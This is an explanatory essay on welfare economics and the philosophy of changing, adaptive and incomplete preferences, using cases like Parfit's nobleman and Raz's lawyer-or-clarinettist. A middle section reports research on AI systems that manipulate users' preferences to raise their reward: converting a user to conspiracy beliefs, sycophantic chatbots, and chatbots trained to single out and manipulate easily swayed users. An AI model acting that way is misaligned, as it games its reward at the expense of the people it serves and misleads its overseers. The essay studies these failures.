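Thoma describes two ways to avoid claiming more precision than people's attitudes support. One is to use a framework that leaves welfare indeterminate when a person's attitudes are. The other is to settle the indeterminate cases using values such as health, openly and under democratic control, and to accept that the result no longer measures only what people themselves want. Thoma considers the choice between them partly moral and political.

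Bernheim and Rangel's framework is more conservative than purification, since an economist can't use it to recommend a correction every time a choice depends on context. Bernheim has still used it to evaluate default options in workplace pension plans. Its weakness is that it often can't rank the options when a nudge would work, because nudges work only on people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. If Joe always took fruit, we could rank the dishes, but moving them wouldn't change his choice.

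### Valuing the freedom to choose

Sugden's opportunity criterion values what people are free to choose, whatever they turn out to want, instead of measuring welfare by their preferences. A cafeteria that sells cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that sells only fruit. If the price of fruit falls and nothing else changes, he can afford everything he could before and more. Neither comparison requires his choices to be consistent. Swapping the positions of the cake and fruit leaves him the same opportunities, so by this criterion neither layout is better.

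Comparing sets of options in this way doesn't rank a cafeteria that sells only cake against one that sells only fruit, because neither offers everything the other does. But Sugden is asking what institutions people could all accept, not what a planner should put on each person's plate. He argues for markets because they let people make any exchange that both sides want. A cafeteria does well by this standard if it sells Joe the lunch he is willing to pay for at the time.

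The criterion relies on Sugden's idea of a responsible person, who treats all their past, present and future actions as their own, even those they would not choose now. When Joe looks in the mirror, he can wish he had eaten fruit, but he accepts that the cake was his choice. So he has no complaint against the cafeteria that gave him the chance to buy it.

Many people would deny that having more options can only benefit someone with an addiction. A person trying to give up drinking may not want a bar next door. Marketing is another problem for this view. Few people object when a baker puts the best-looking cakes in the window, but pumping the smell of baking into a supermarket to change customers' mood looks more like manipulation. Both leave customers free to buy the same things, so anyone who wants to forbid one and allow the other needs a reason besides the number of options.

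These are good objections to using opportunity as the only standard for judging institutions, but they don't undermine it as a partial standard. Joe has a reason to want both dishes on sale even if nobody knows which is better for him. The manager also has to choose a layout, and the criterion helps only by ruling out layouts that deprive customers of a choice.

### When a satisfied preference does a person no good

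People can have coherent preferences whose satisfaction does them no good. Welfare economists, however, usually assume that satisfying a person's true preferences is good for that person. If they established that Joe truly prefers fruit, they would conclude that giving him fruit makes him better off.

One reason is false belief. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, and a doctor tells Joe that he must avoid sugar. Joe now takes fruit in every layout and never regrets it. His reasoning is sound and his preferences are coherent, but he has no medical reason to give up cake. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, fruit counts as unambiguously better for him than cake, unless the economist learns about the mix-up and discards these choices.

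Sunstein and Thaler would avoid this result by asking what Joe would choose with complete information. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly counts only informed preferences. This approach handles the blood test well, because Joe would presumably want cake again if he knew the truth. But it is often much harder to say what people would want if they knew everything relevant.

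Satisfying a well-informed preference need not make a person better off when the preference concerns other people. Suppose Joe wants fruit pickers in a distant country to earn more, and fully understands their situation. Years later their wages rise for reasons unrelated to him, and he never hears about it. His preference is satisfied and the pickers are better off, but nothing in his own life has changed. Hausman argues that people's choices can express concern for others even though the benefits to others are not part of the choosers' own well-being.

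The difference affects how economists add up the benefits of a policy. Suppose a reform would give the pickers $100 in total, and Joe would pay $20 for it to happen. An economist who counts every satisfied preference as a gain in welfare would put the benefit at $120. But the $20 measures how much Joe cares about the pickers, and if he never learns of the reform, it is hard to find any gain to him that would justify adding the $20 to their $100.

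Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that only a person's preferences about their own life should count. Thoma likewise sets altruistic choices aside when discussing what people want for themselves. This restriction deals with the pickers, but other cases are less clear. A father's wish that his daughter recover from an illness is about her, but his life surely goes better if she does. To decide whether his wish counts, we would need to know which events make his own life go better, and a theory on which welfare consists in satisfied preferences was meant to tell us that.

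Hausman avoids this circle by treating preferences as evidence of welfare. They are good evidence when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and aren't reasoning badly. So economists can often rely on choices without claiming that welfare consists of satisfied preferences. Joe usually knows better than the manager which lunch will suit him. But if his choice changes whenever the dishes swap places, it is weak evidence that either dish is better for him.

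Thoma notes that some economists defer to people's choices to respect their autonomy, whether or not people are good judges of their own well-being. For this reason, one might help Joe send money to the fruit pickers even if he gains nothing from it. But respect for autonomy is mainly a reason to defer to decisions that people actually make. It does much less to justify a manager putting fruit in front to satisfy a preference that Joe has never expressed and might not recognise as his own.

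## Preferences that change, and what a person would want on reflection

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will hand over the land automatically unless his wife agrees to cancel it, and asks her to promise never to agree, whatever he says later. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to release him. Parfit uses the story to ask whether she owes her loyalty to the younger man or the older one.

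The nobleman's preferences can satisfy every axiom at both ages. He abandons his plan because he has come to think that he should keep the land, and he would think so however far off the decision was. Present bias, by contrast, makes people abandon their plans when a temptation is close. An observer could recover both of the nobleman's utility functions perfectly and still not know which one to serve.

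Parfit suggests that a person's survival over time consists largely in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. When they are weak, we might call the older nobleman a later self of the younger one. His wife may then feel that she made her promise to someone who no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. If a smoker has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging because craving clouds his judgement. The wife cannot dismiss the nobleman's change of mind for that reason, because his judgement is clear.

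Thinking of him as two selves also weakens the young man's claim. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the man who inherits the estates is almost another person, the young socialist is giving away land that will belong to someone else.

### Learning, adapting and being transformed

People can reverse a preference without changing their goals. Suppose the nobleman assigns a utility of 10 to the peasants owning the land and prospering, 0 to their losing it to moneylenders, and 4 to keeping the estate and running it kindly. If he thinks the peasants have an 80% chance of prospering, giving the land away has an expected utility of 8, so he prefers it. He then learns that moneylenders took most of the plots in a neighbouring district, and lowers his estimate to 30%. The expected utility of giving the land away falls to 3, so he now prefers to keep the estate.

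The younger and older nobleman agree about what matters, and the younger one would have reached the same conclusion from the same news, so an observer should serve the later preference. But he would also have changed his mind if he had still believed in the 80% and had come to value the peasants' prosperity at less than 5. Someone who sees only the reversal can't tell whether he learned something or came to care less. The same difficulty arises with people who are still discovering their own tastes.

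Poor circumstances can change preferences in a more troubling way. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what they can get. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he expected to go without, so his indifference is a poor reason not to give him any. Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, which contains the chapter, also considers the extreme case in which people's preferences adapt completely to whatever happens. Every policy would then satisfy them, so a planner who aimed to satisfy preferences would have no reason to choose one over another.

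Sen raised a similar concern about people in lasting poverty, who may limit what they "dare to desire", a phrase that LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes from his 1985 work. He cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Some widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain. Whether or not they did, an economist who relied on these answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

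People can have good reason to adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who will never be tall enough for professional basketball does well to take up something else and love it. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal determines which ones are. Relying on that appraisal protects people from outsiders who think they know better. It works less well if hardship has also shaped the standards people use to appraise their preferences, as it may have for the widows.

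Some experiences change what a person cares about. In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. They say you can't understand what it is like until you join them. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence about whether you should, because they now judge by vampires' preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn in no other way and also changes your priorities. She thinks having a first child can be transformative, as can receiving a cochlear implant after being deaf from birth.

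Several philosophers reply that people can know a good deal in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a friend become a parent, gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Surveys of parents also help, but Sarah Moss points out that if half of all parents call the experience miraculous, you can conclude that your own chance of finding it so is 50% only if you know that you don't belong to some group whose chance is different.

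Even perfect forecasts would not solve the problem that people's values change. Suppose a couple have a child and are delighted, but would also have been content without one. Each outcome satisfies the preferences they would have after it. Sunstein's test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off by their own judgement. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that this test can fail to give a single answer in such cases. The philosopher Pettigrew, who has looked for a better test, describes how someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

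### Which self should decide

Judging a choice only by the preferences a person has when making it can lead to conclusions that seem foolish. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He loves fast rides now but expects to dislike them by then. If only his present tastes count, he should pay whenever the trip is worth more than £50 to him today.

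A defender of the present self can answer that Erik wants to go on rides only while he enjoys them. That is probably true of most pleasures. Ideals are different. The young nobleman, for example, wants the peasants to have the land even if he later stops caring about them.

Going by the later self's preferences is worse, because the choice may shape those preferences. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceived now, she would be glad of her choice even though it was a bad one, because she would come to love that particular child too much to wish she had had any other.

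Pettigrew thinks asking "will I be glad I did it?" involves the wrong comparison, and illustrates this with two pills. Pill A makes you love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but chocolate slightly more. Pill B makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can have pill A followed by lemon sorbet or pill B followed by chocolate ice cream. After pill A you would wish you were eating chocolate, and after pill B you would be glad you weren't eating lemon. Yet pill A is clearly the better choice, because you would be eating something you love.

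Pettigrew's own proposal is to weigh all of a person's selves. The value of an option is

V(option) = α₁u₁(option) + α₂u₂(option) + … + αₙuₙ(option),

where uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time i if the person takes that option, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Aneri, for example, can become a conservation officer or join the police, where she would have little freedom to direct her own work. Her past and present selves give the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will gradually come to value conformity more, and her future self will give that job 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. With equal weights, the police job scores (3 + 3 + 10)/3 ≈ 5.3 and the conservation job 5, so she should join the police. With a weight of w on her future self, the police job scores 3 + 7w, which exceeds 5 only if w is above 2/7, or about 29%.

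The result therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew holds that rationality barely restricts them, though he thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values and memories are closer to those of the present self. This supports the young nobleman, whose later self will differ greatly from him. But Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a counterexample. Fernanda wants to commit a tenth of her retirement savings to quirky portraits, but knows that once she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to favour her later self, whose values seem morally better. Pettigrew's framework allows this, but an observer who sets the weights this way relies on a moral view that did not come from Fernanda's choices.

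The weights also mean little unless the utilities are all on the same scale, and comparing a young man's 10 with the 10 of the old man he becomes is as difficult as comparing the 10s of two different people. Pettigrew uses the gambles people would accept to help measure how much they value things. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers would not value a climb in the same way if nothing could go wrong, and someone who starts a new life may similarly value the uncertainty about who they will become. A method that treats risk as having no value of its own would misjudge the value of both experiences.

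In Aneri's case, the police job scores highest because it would turn her into someone who is easy to satisfy with police work. Pettigrew limits this effect by giving less weight to a future self the more its values differ from her present ones. But anyone who can change a person's preferences can still raise the total either by giving the person what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

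### A helper that can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this request and order fast food. Alice is in the nobleman's position, and the assistant is in his wife's. Now suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about health worked better in training than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant then helps to cause her desire for fast food, and she is sincerely content.

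To the usual model of choices over time, which has a single fixed reward function, Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ. It covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. A transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the machine's action a in situation s produces both a new situation s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. If no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose evaluation counts.

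Bob's case is the simplest. At each step, a recommender system can show him a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose Bob rates each step as it happens, and the system maximises the total of his ratings. Doing nothing scores 0 while he is in his natural state. Showing him conspiracy theories brings the total to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

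Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose:

| Objective | What the machine maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's view at that step | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the person's view at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step by the person's view at the start | The person can't legitimately change their mind |
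| Natural shifts | Each step by the views the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help them develop better views |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, without altering how the person's views develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic | The next step only | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one "correct" view | Someone has to choose that view |
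| Unambiguous benefit | An efficient policy that every possible view rates at least as high as inaction | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Under final reward, converting Bob is worthwhile even in a single step, because he approves of the conversion once he believes. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can earn a high score by flattering the judge or hiding a flaw, as well as by answering well.

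Initial reward seems safer, because the machine can't directly increase its reward by changing how Bob will judge it. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the machine learns his preferences, though, the best policy is to keep him believing them, and to convert him again if he ever stops. The paper calls this lock-in. Retraining the machine periodically may not help, since Bob will still believe the theories and say again that he wants more of them.

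A machine that optimizes a person's initial reward can even change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. In an example the paper adapts from a later book by Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. A machine serving that ambition encourages him until he succeeds and finds that he hates the life. Under this objective, the machine should keep pushing him, because his original self still rates every day as a poet highly. Picking a privileged reward function leads to the same result if the function chosen is young Derek's.

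Changing how far ahead the machine plans does not reliably help either. Suppose an assistant scores 5 points a day for satisfying its user. It could instead spend a week scoring 0 while it makes the user easier to please, then score 6 a day after that. It would lose 35 points in that week and regain them at one point a day, so any assistant that plans more than 42 days ahead does better by influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, a machine that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. A machine that plans only a short way ahead won't attempt slow influence of this kind, but it will also ignore delayed harms. For example, a recommender that considers only the next click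 will choose clickbait, even though users soon lose trust in it.

The objective of unambiguous benefit, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, does permit influence. A policy π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach,

and the machine picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on for one view without being worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies. The condition can also exclude good teaching. If a tutor could bring a bored student to love mathematics, but some version of the student would rather have kept the evenings free, that version can veto the lessons.

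A rule against conspiracy theories would not solve the problem in Bob's example. We could keep every number and change the story, so that the machine plays difficult music to someone who dislikes it at first and later treasures it. Many people would welcome that influence. But the mathematics is the same in both stories, so any formula that uses only these rewards and transitions gives the same result for both. That is a strong reason to think that developers have to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Better data about people would not remove the problem, because Carroll and colleagues already give the machine complete knowledge of the person's possible reward functions and how they change.

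The model leaves out potentially useful information about how people view changes in their own preferences. The bored student may already want to become someone who enjoys mathematics, and Bob may dread becoming a believer. The model's reward functions represent such wishes only indirectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that preferences change too much to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They argue that it should instead meet the standards we would set for a good assistant. Those standards would still have to specify what the assistant should do when Alice asks for fast food.

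### Chatbots that change their users' minds

Recent experiments show that chatbots can change what people want, and that training can encourage this. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments in which 1,604 people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on those ratings would have favoured the chatbot that made people less conciliatory.

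In work presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots with simulated users and rewarded the chatbots for winning the users' approval. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product that year. It withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model flattered users, and traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

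Political views can shift as well. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The conversations changed their opinions, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. This is a much smaller change than a socialist becoming a contented landowner. People can change their opinion of a policy because they learned a fact about it, without changing what they care about, and the experiment on personal conflicts measured intentions shortly after a conversation. The evidence that chatbots can change particular attitudes is stronger than the evidence that they can change what someone cares about in a way that lasts for years.

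### What an informed person would want

If neither the earlier nor the later self automatically has authority, we could ask what the person would want if they saw everything clearly. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour expresses, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Economists who practise preference purification try to correct particular choices in this way. Harsanyi judged social policy by people's true preferences, but excluded those based on hostile feelings such as envy and malice.

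Philosophers have developed the idea into full-information theories of welfare, which equate what is good for a person with what they would want if fully informed. A simple version fails because a fully informed tourist would have no use for a guidebook, but the actual tourist needs one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed person would want their actual, ignorant self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. An informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead, and Lonnie would presumably agree once a doctor explained it.

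The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to the whole of humanity in 2004. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. A powerful AI system would predict these wishes and act on them only where they agreed. Yudkowsky's first example is a man who must pick one of two boxes and asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. A helper who knows that he wants the diamond and that it is in box B should give him box B.

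Yudkowsky recognised that most cases are harder, and named three ways extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" is uncertainty about where a person's growth would lead, and "muddle" is conflict among their wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The case of the man with the boxes involves almost none of these, but the nobleman's could involve all three.

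### Whether the informed self can speak for the actual one

The order in which someone learns things may affect what they end up wanting. Suppose the nobleman gives the peasants' interests a weight of 0.5 relative to his own comfort, and will give up the land if the weight is above 0.5. A year in a village moves the weight halfway towards 1, and a year at court moves it halfway towards 0. If he goes to the village first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so he keeps the land. If he goes to court first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so he gives the land away, even though he has had the same two experiences. Continuing to alternate between them doesn't settle his choice, because the weight ends up close to 1/3 after each year at court and 2/3 after each year in the village.

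The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no single point of view from which a person could appreciate all the lives they might lead. Some lives depend on ignorance. For example, someone who knows what the outside world offers can't know what it is like to live in an Amish community without that knowledge. The informed person could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recall all of them at the end, but Sobel doubted that someone suddenly flooded with so many memories could compare them well.

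Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character. To understand a daring life from the inside, a timid person might have to become daring, and would then judge the timid life differently. It would be unclear why the actual person should accept the verdict of someone who had taken on every outlook needed to appreciate every life. Some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and Sobel worried that an informed self might regard our ordinary lives in much the same way and wish us dead.

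Defenders can answer the problem of order by counting one option as better for a person only if it comes out ahead whatever order the person learns things in, and accepting that the rest is undetermined. Lonnie would choose clear fluids whatever order he learned things in. The test gives no answer for the nobleman, and there may not be one. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in 2013 that the different informed selves could instead bargain, as delegates in an imagined parliament. No single mind would then have to take in every life, but someone must decide how many votes each delegate gets, and as with Pettigrew's weights, that decision can matter a great deal.

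One reply to the charge of remoteness is that Railton's informed adviser is supposed to want what is good for the actual person given that person's limits, as a good doctor does, so an adviser who felt contempt for ordinary lives might have failed at the task. This reply works only if we have a standard of good advice that doesn't depend on what the adviser happens to want, and the theory was supposed to avoid needing one. A more promising reply is to keep the informed self close to the actual person, by giving someone's informed wishes authority only as far as the person would accept each step that leads to them.

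That restriction rules out conclusions the person would find alien, but a skilful persuader also leads people through steps they accept. A helper that can foresee how the nobleman would reach either conclusion can choose which path to show him. Asking why he would accept each step helps. If the older man tells his wife about the moneylenders, she can consider whether the young socialist would have changed his mind on hearing the same facts, and release him if so. If he can say only that he has grown used to the idea of being rich, she has a reason to keep her promise.

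## People with incomplete or competing values

Unlike Parfit's nobleman, who knows what he wants at each age, some people can't rank their options even at a single moment. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes a person, here called Clara, who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. The completeness axiom implies that if she prefers neither, she is indifferent between them.

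We can test this by improving one of the options slightly. Suppose the law firm offers Clara another $10,000 a year. If she had been indifferent, the extra money should tip the balance, but she may find the choice just as hard as before. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument:

1. Clara prefers neither law nor music.
2. She prefers law with the raise to law without it.
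3. She does not prefer law with the raise to music.
4. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would prefer law with the raise to music.
5. So she is not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

No utility function can represent these attitudes. It would have to give law and music the same number and law with the raise a higher number, so it would rank law with the raise above music.

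Savage hinted at such a test in 1954 as a way of telling preference from indifference. Raz and others later applied the argument to value, concluding that neither career is better for Clara and that the two are not equally good. This is a stronger claim than one about her preferences, because she could fail to rank two careers even if one would be better for her.

### Why neither career seems better

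The simplest explanation is that one career is better for Clara, but she doesn't know enough to tell which. In *Hard Choices*, Chang responds with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that people have authority over how things taste to them, so the diner isn't missing any information.

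However, it is easier to compare two slices of pie than to compare pie with sorbet. A diner might notice a difference of 1 unit of tastiness between the slices, but miss any difference smaller than 5 between pie and sorbet. The diner would then make all three judgements Chang describes, even if every dessert had an exact place on one scale. The example makes ignorance a less plausible explanation, but the judgements don't rule it out.

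Broome and others prefer to explain such cases by vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that law would be better for Clara. This explanation assumes little, since we already know that many words are vague. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparable options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports many counterexamples to the principle behind that argument. Chang objects that if the difficulty were only vagueness, Clara could reasonably settle it arbitrarily, which wouldn't explain why such choices are hard.

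Raz holds that the careers are incomparable. Clara has good reasons for each and may reasonably choose either. He also thinks that refusing to compare things can be part of valuing them. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since that would mean people who chose the money were acting against reason. He thinks they have chosen a different kind of life, in which they are not capable of that sort of companionship.

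Chang argues that the careers can be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, using an imagined line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang holds that such a small difference can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Working back up the line, we can conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. This looks similar to the faulty argument that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes a person bald. A defender of incomparability can reply that comparability fades somewhere along the line without a sharp boundary.

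Clara might make the same choices under each explanation, but the help she needs depends on which one is right. If she lacks information, a month at the law firm might settle the matter. If "better" is vague, more facts won't settle it, though she could decide more exactly what she wants from a career. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, a helper can't find the better one because neither is better. Chang suggests that Clara can then commit to one career, and that doing so gives her a new reason to stick with it. A helper that chose for her would take away that opportunity.

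### Several utility functions at once

Economists can represent incomplete preferences by replacing the single utility function with a set of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that this works for lotteries if a person's preferences satisfy the other axioms of expected utility and the range of prizes meets a technical condition. In a simple version, the rule is:

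x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) for every function u in the set.

If the functions disagree, the person has no preference between x and y. Suppose Clara has two functions, one that gives more weight to financial security and one that gives more weight to artistic fulfilment:

| | Law | Law with $10,000 raise | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, u₁ | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fulfilment, u₂ | 3 | 4 | 8 |

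Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, so she prefers law with the raise. But they rank law and music in opposite orders, with or without the raise. No single function could represent this pattern.

A large enough raise would put law ahead of music on both u₁ and u₂. If each $10,000 of salary adds 1 to both of law's numbers, the raise must exceed $50,000. A pay cut of more than $20,000 would put music ahead on both. Between those limits, Clara has no preference.

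*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests that Clara's two functions could stand for tastes she thinks she might have in future, rather than tastes she has now. In other applications, the decision maker is a group, such as a family, and each member has their own function.

The rule can rank gambles even when it can't rank their outcomes. Suppose Clara faces a version of a case invented by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Gamble X gives her law with the raise if a coin lands heads, and music with an equally valuable raise if it lands tails. Gamble Y gives her music on heads and law on tails, with no raise. X has an expected utility of 6 on u₁ and 6.5 on u₂, while Y has 5 and 5.5, so she prefers X. Yet however the coin lands, she has no preference between what X gives her and what Y would have given her. Hare thinks she should still take X. That seems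 right, since X offers the same chances of each career plus a guaranteed raise. So a helper can often do something useful without knowing which career is better.

### What a choice between unranked options reveals

Suppose Clara turns down the law firm's improved offer and joins an orchestra. An observer who assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that she likes music at least as much as law with the raise, and more than law without it. But if her preferences may have gaps, her choice shows only that she doesn't prefer law with the raise, so at least one of her functions ranks music at least as high. Her choice doesn't show that she would be less satisfied as a lawyer or that she would choose music again.

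If Clara later leaves the orchestra for the law firm at the original salary, she loses the raise, just as Ines could lose her bonus by moving from teaching to nursing and back. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that people with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in circles when they have to choose something. An observer who models Clara with a single utility function would have to treat one of her choices as an error, even though neither went against a preference she had between the options in front of her.

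Repeated choices give more evidence. Suppose Clara often has to choose between practising the clarinet and doing paid legal work for an evening. She chooses practice over worse-paid work half the time, and better-paid work over worse-paid work 95% of the time. The noisily rational formula then gives practice and the worse-paid work the same value, so it predicts that she will choose the better-paid work over practice 95% of the time. If she still chooses practice over the better-paid work half the time, the formula is wrong.

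But such data would not prove that her preferences are incomplete, because how much she likes legal work in general might vary from one evening to the next, as Franz's taste in drinks did.

### Evidence of indecision

An observer can learn more by letting people choose several options or none. Eliaz and Ok argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness* (2006) that choices can sometimes distinguish people who don't care which option they get from people who can't decide. Suppose we ask Clara to mark every acceptable option among law, law with the raise and music. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would mark only law with the raise. With the two functions above, she would mark both law with the raise and music, since nothing on the list is better than either.

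Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, used this idea in an experiment in which 273 people chose from 50 menus of gift cards. They could pick more than one card, and some could also postpone choosing at a small cost. By Gerasimou's 2026 figures, utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33% of participants, models of incomplete preferences best explained another 22%, and no model fitted the rest well. People who could postpone choosing also chose more consistently, as in an earlier study, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). Forcing people to choose may therefore cause some of the inconsistency in other experiments.

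Careers and gift cards are matters of taste, but people can also be unable to rank options because they are unsure of the facts. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, let people bet on which of two shapes was larger, or leave the choice of bet partly to chance. Indifference could explain 32% of the decisions people left to chance, and a liking for spreading risk another 38%. The remaining 30% did not fit even a very broad class of complete preferences. Everyone wanted to win the money, so the incompleteness came from imprecise beliefs about the shapes and is only indirect evidence about tastes.

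Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. 26% answered "Don't know" at least once. These respondents took longer over their answers, which suggests they were not rushing through the survey. But Burone and Decancq leave open whether these people found the trade-offs unfamiliar, had not yet formed a preference or faced values that cannot be compared.

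Some people's preferences may not fit even a set of utility functions. Such a set allows gaps but not cycles, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both gaps and cycles in the same experimental data, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under risk that allows both.

### Preferences built from values

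For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, incompleteness is one sign of a deeper problem with using preferences to guide AI systems. They criticise a cluster of four claims, which they call the preferentist approach:

- People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design AI systems by that standard.
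- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- It is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

On one view, people build their preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty and honesty, and a ranking of those preferences leaves the reasons and values out. We can predict what Clara will think of a new job if we know that she turned down the last one because it left her no time to play, but not if we know only that she turned it down.

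They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Clara first evaluates each career by each of her values, so law might do well on security and badly on artistic fulfilment. She then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has. In their own example, someone must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be able to evaluate both countries very precisely on each value and still have no overall ranking.

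Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be good enough for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Problems arise when a developer uses a single reward function for an assistant that helps with everything.

They think such an assistant should follow standards that suit its role, as a good human assistant would. It would not assume it knew what a person wants. When a choice was hard, it would help the person understand the options but take no view on which was best. It would give weight to people's values as well as their immediate requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help harm others.

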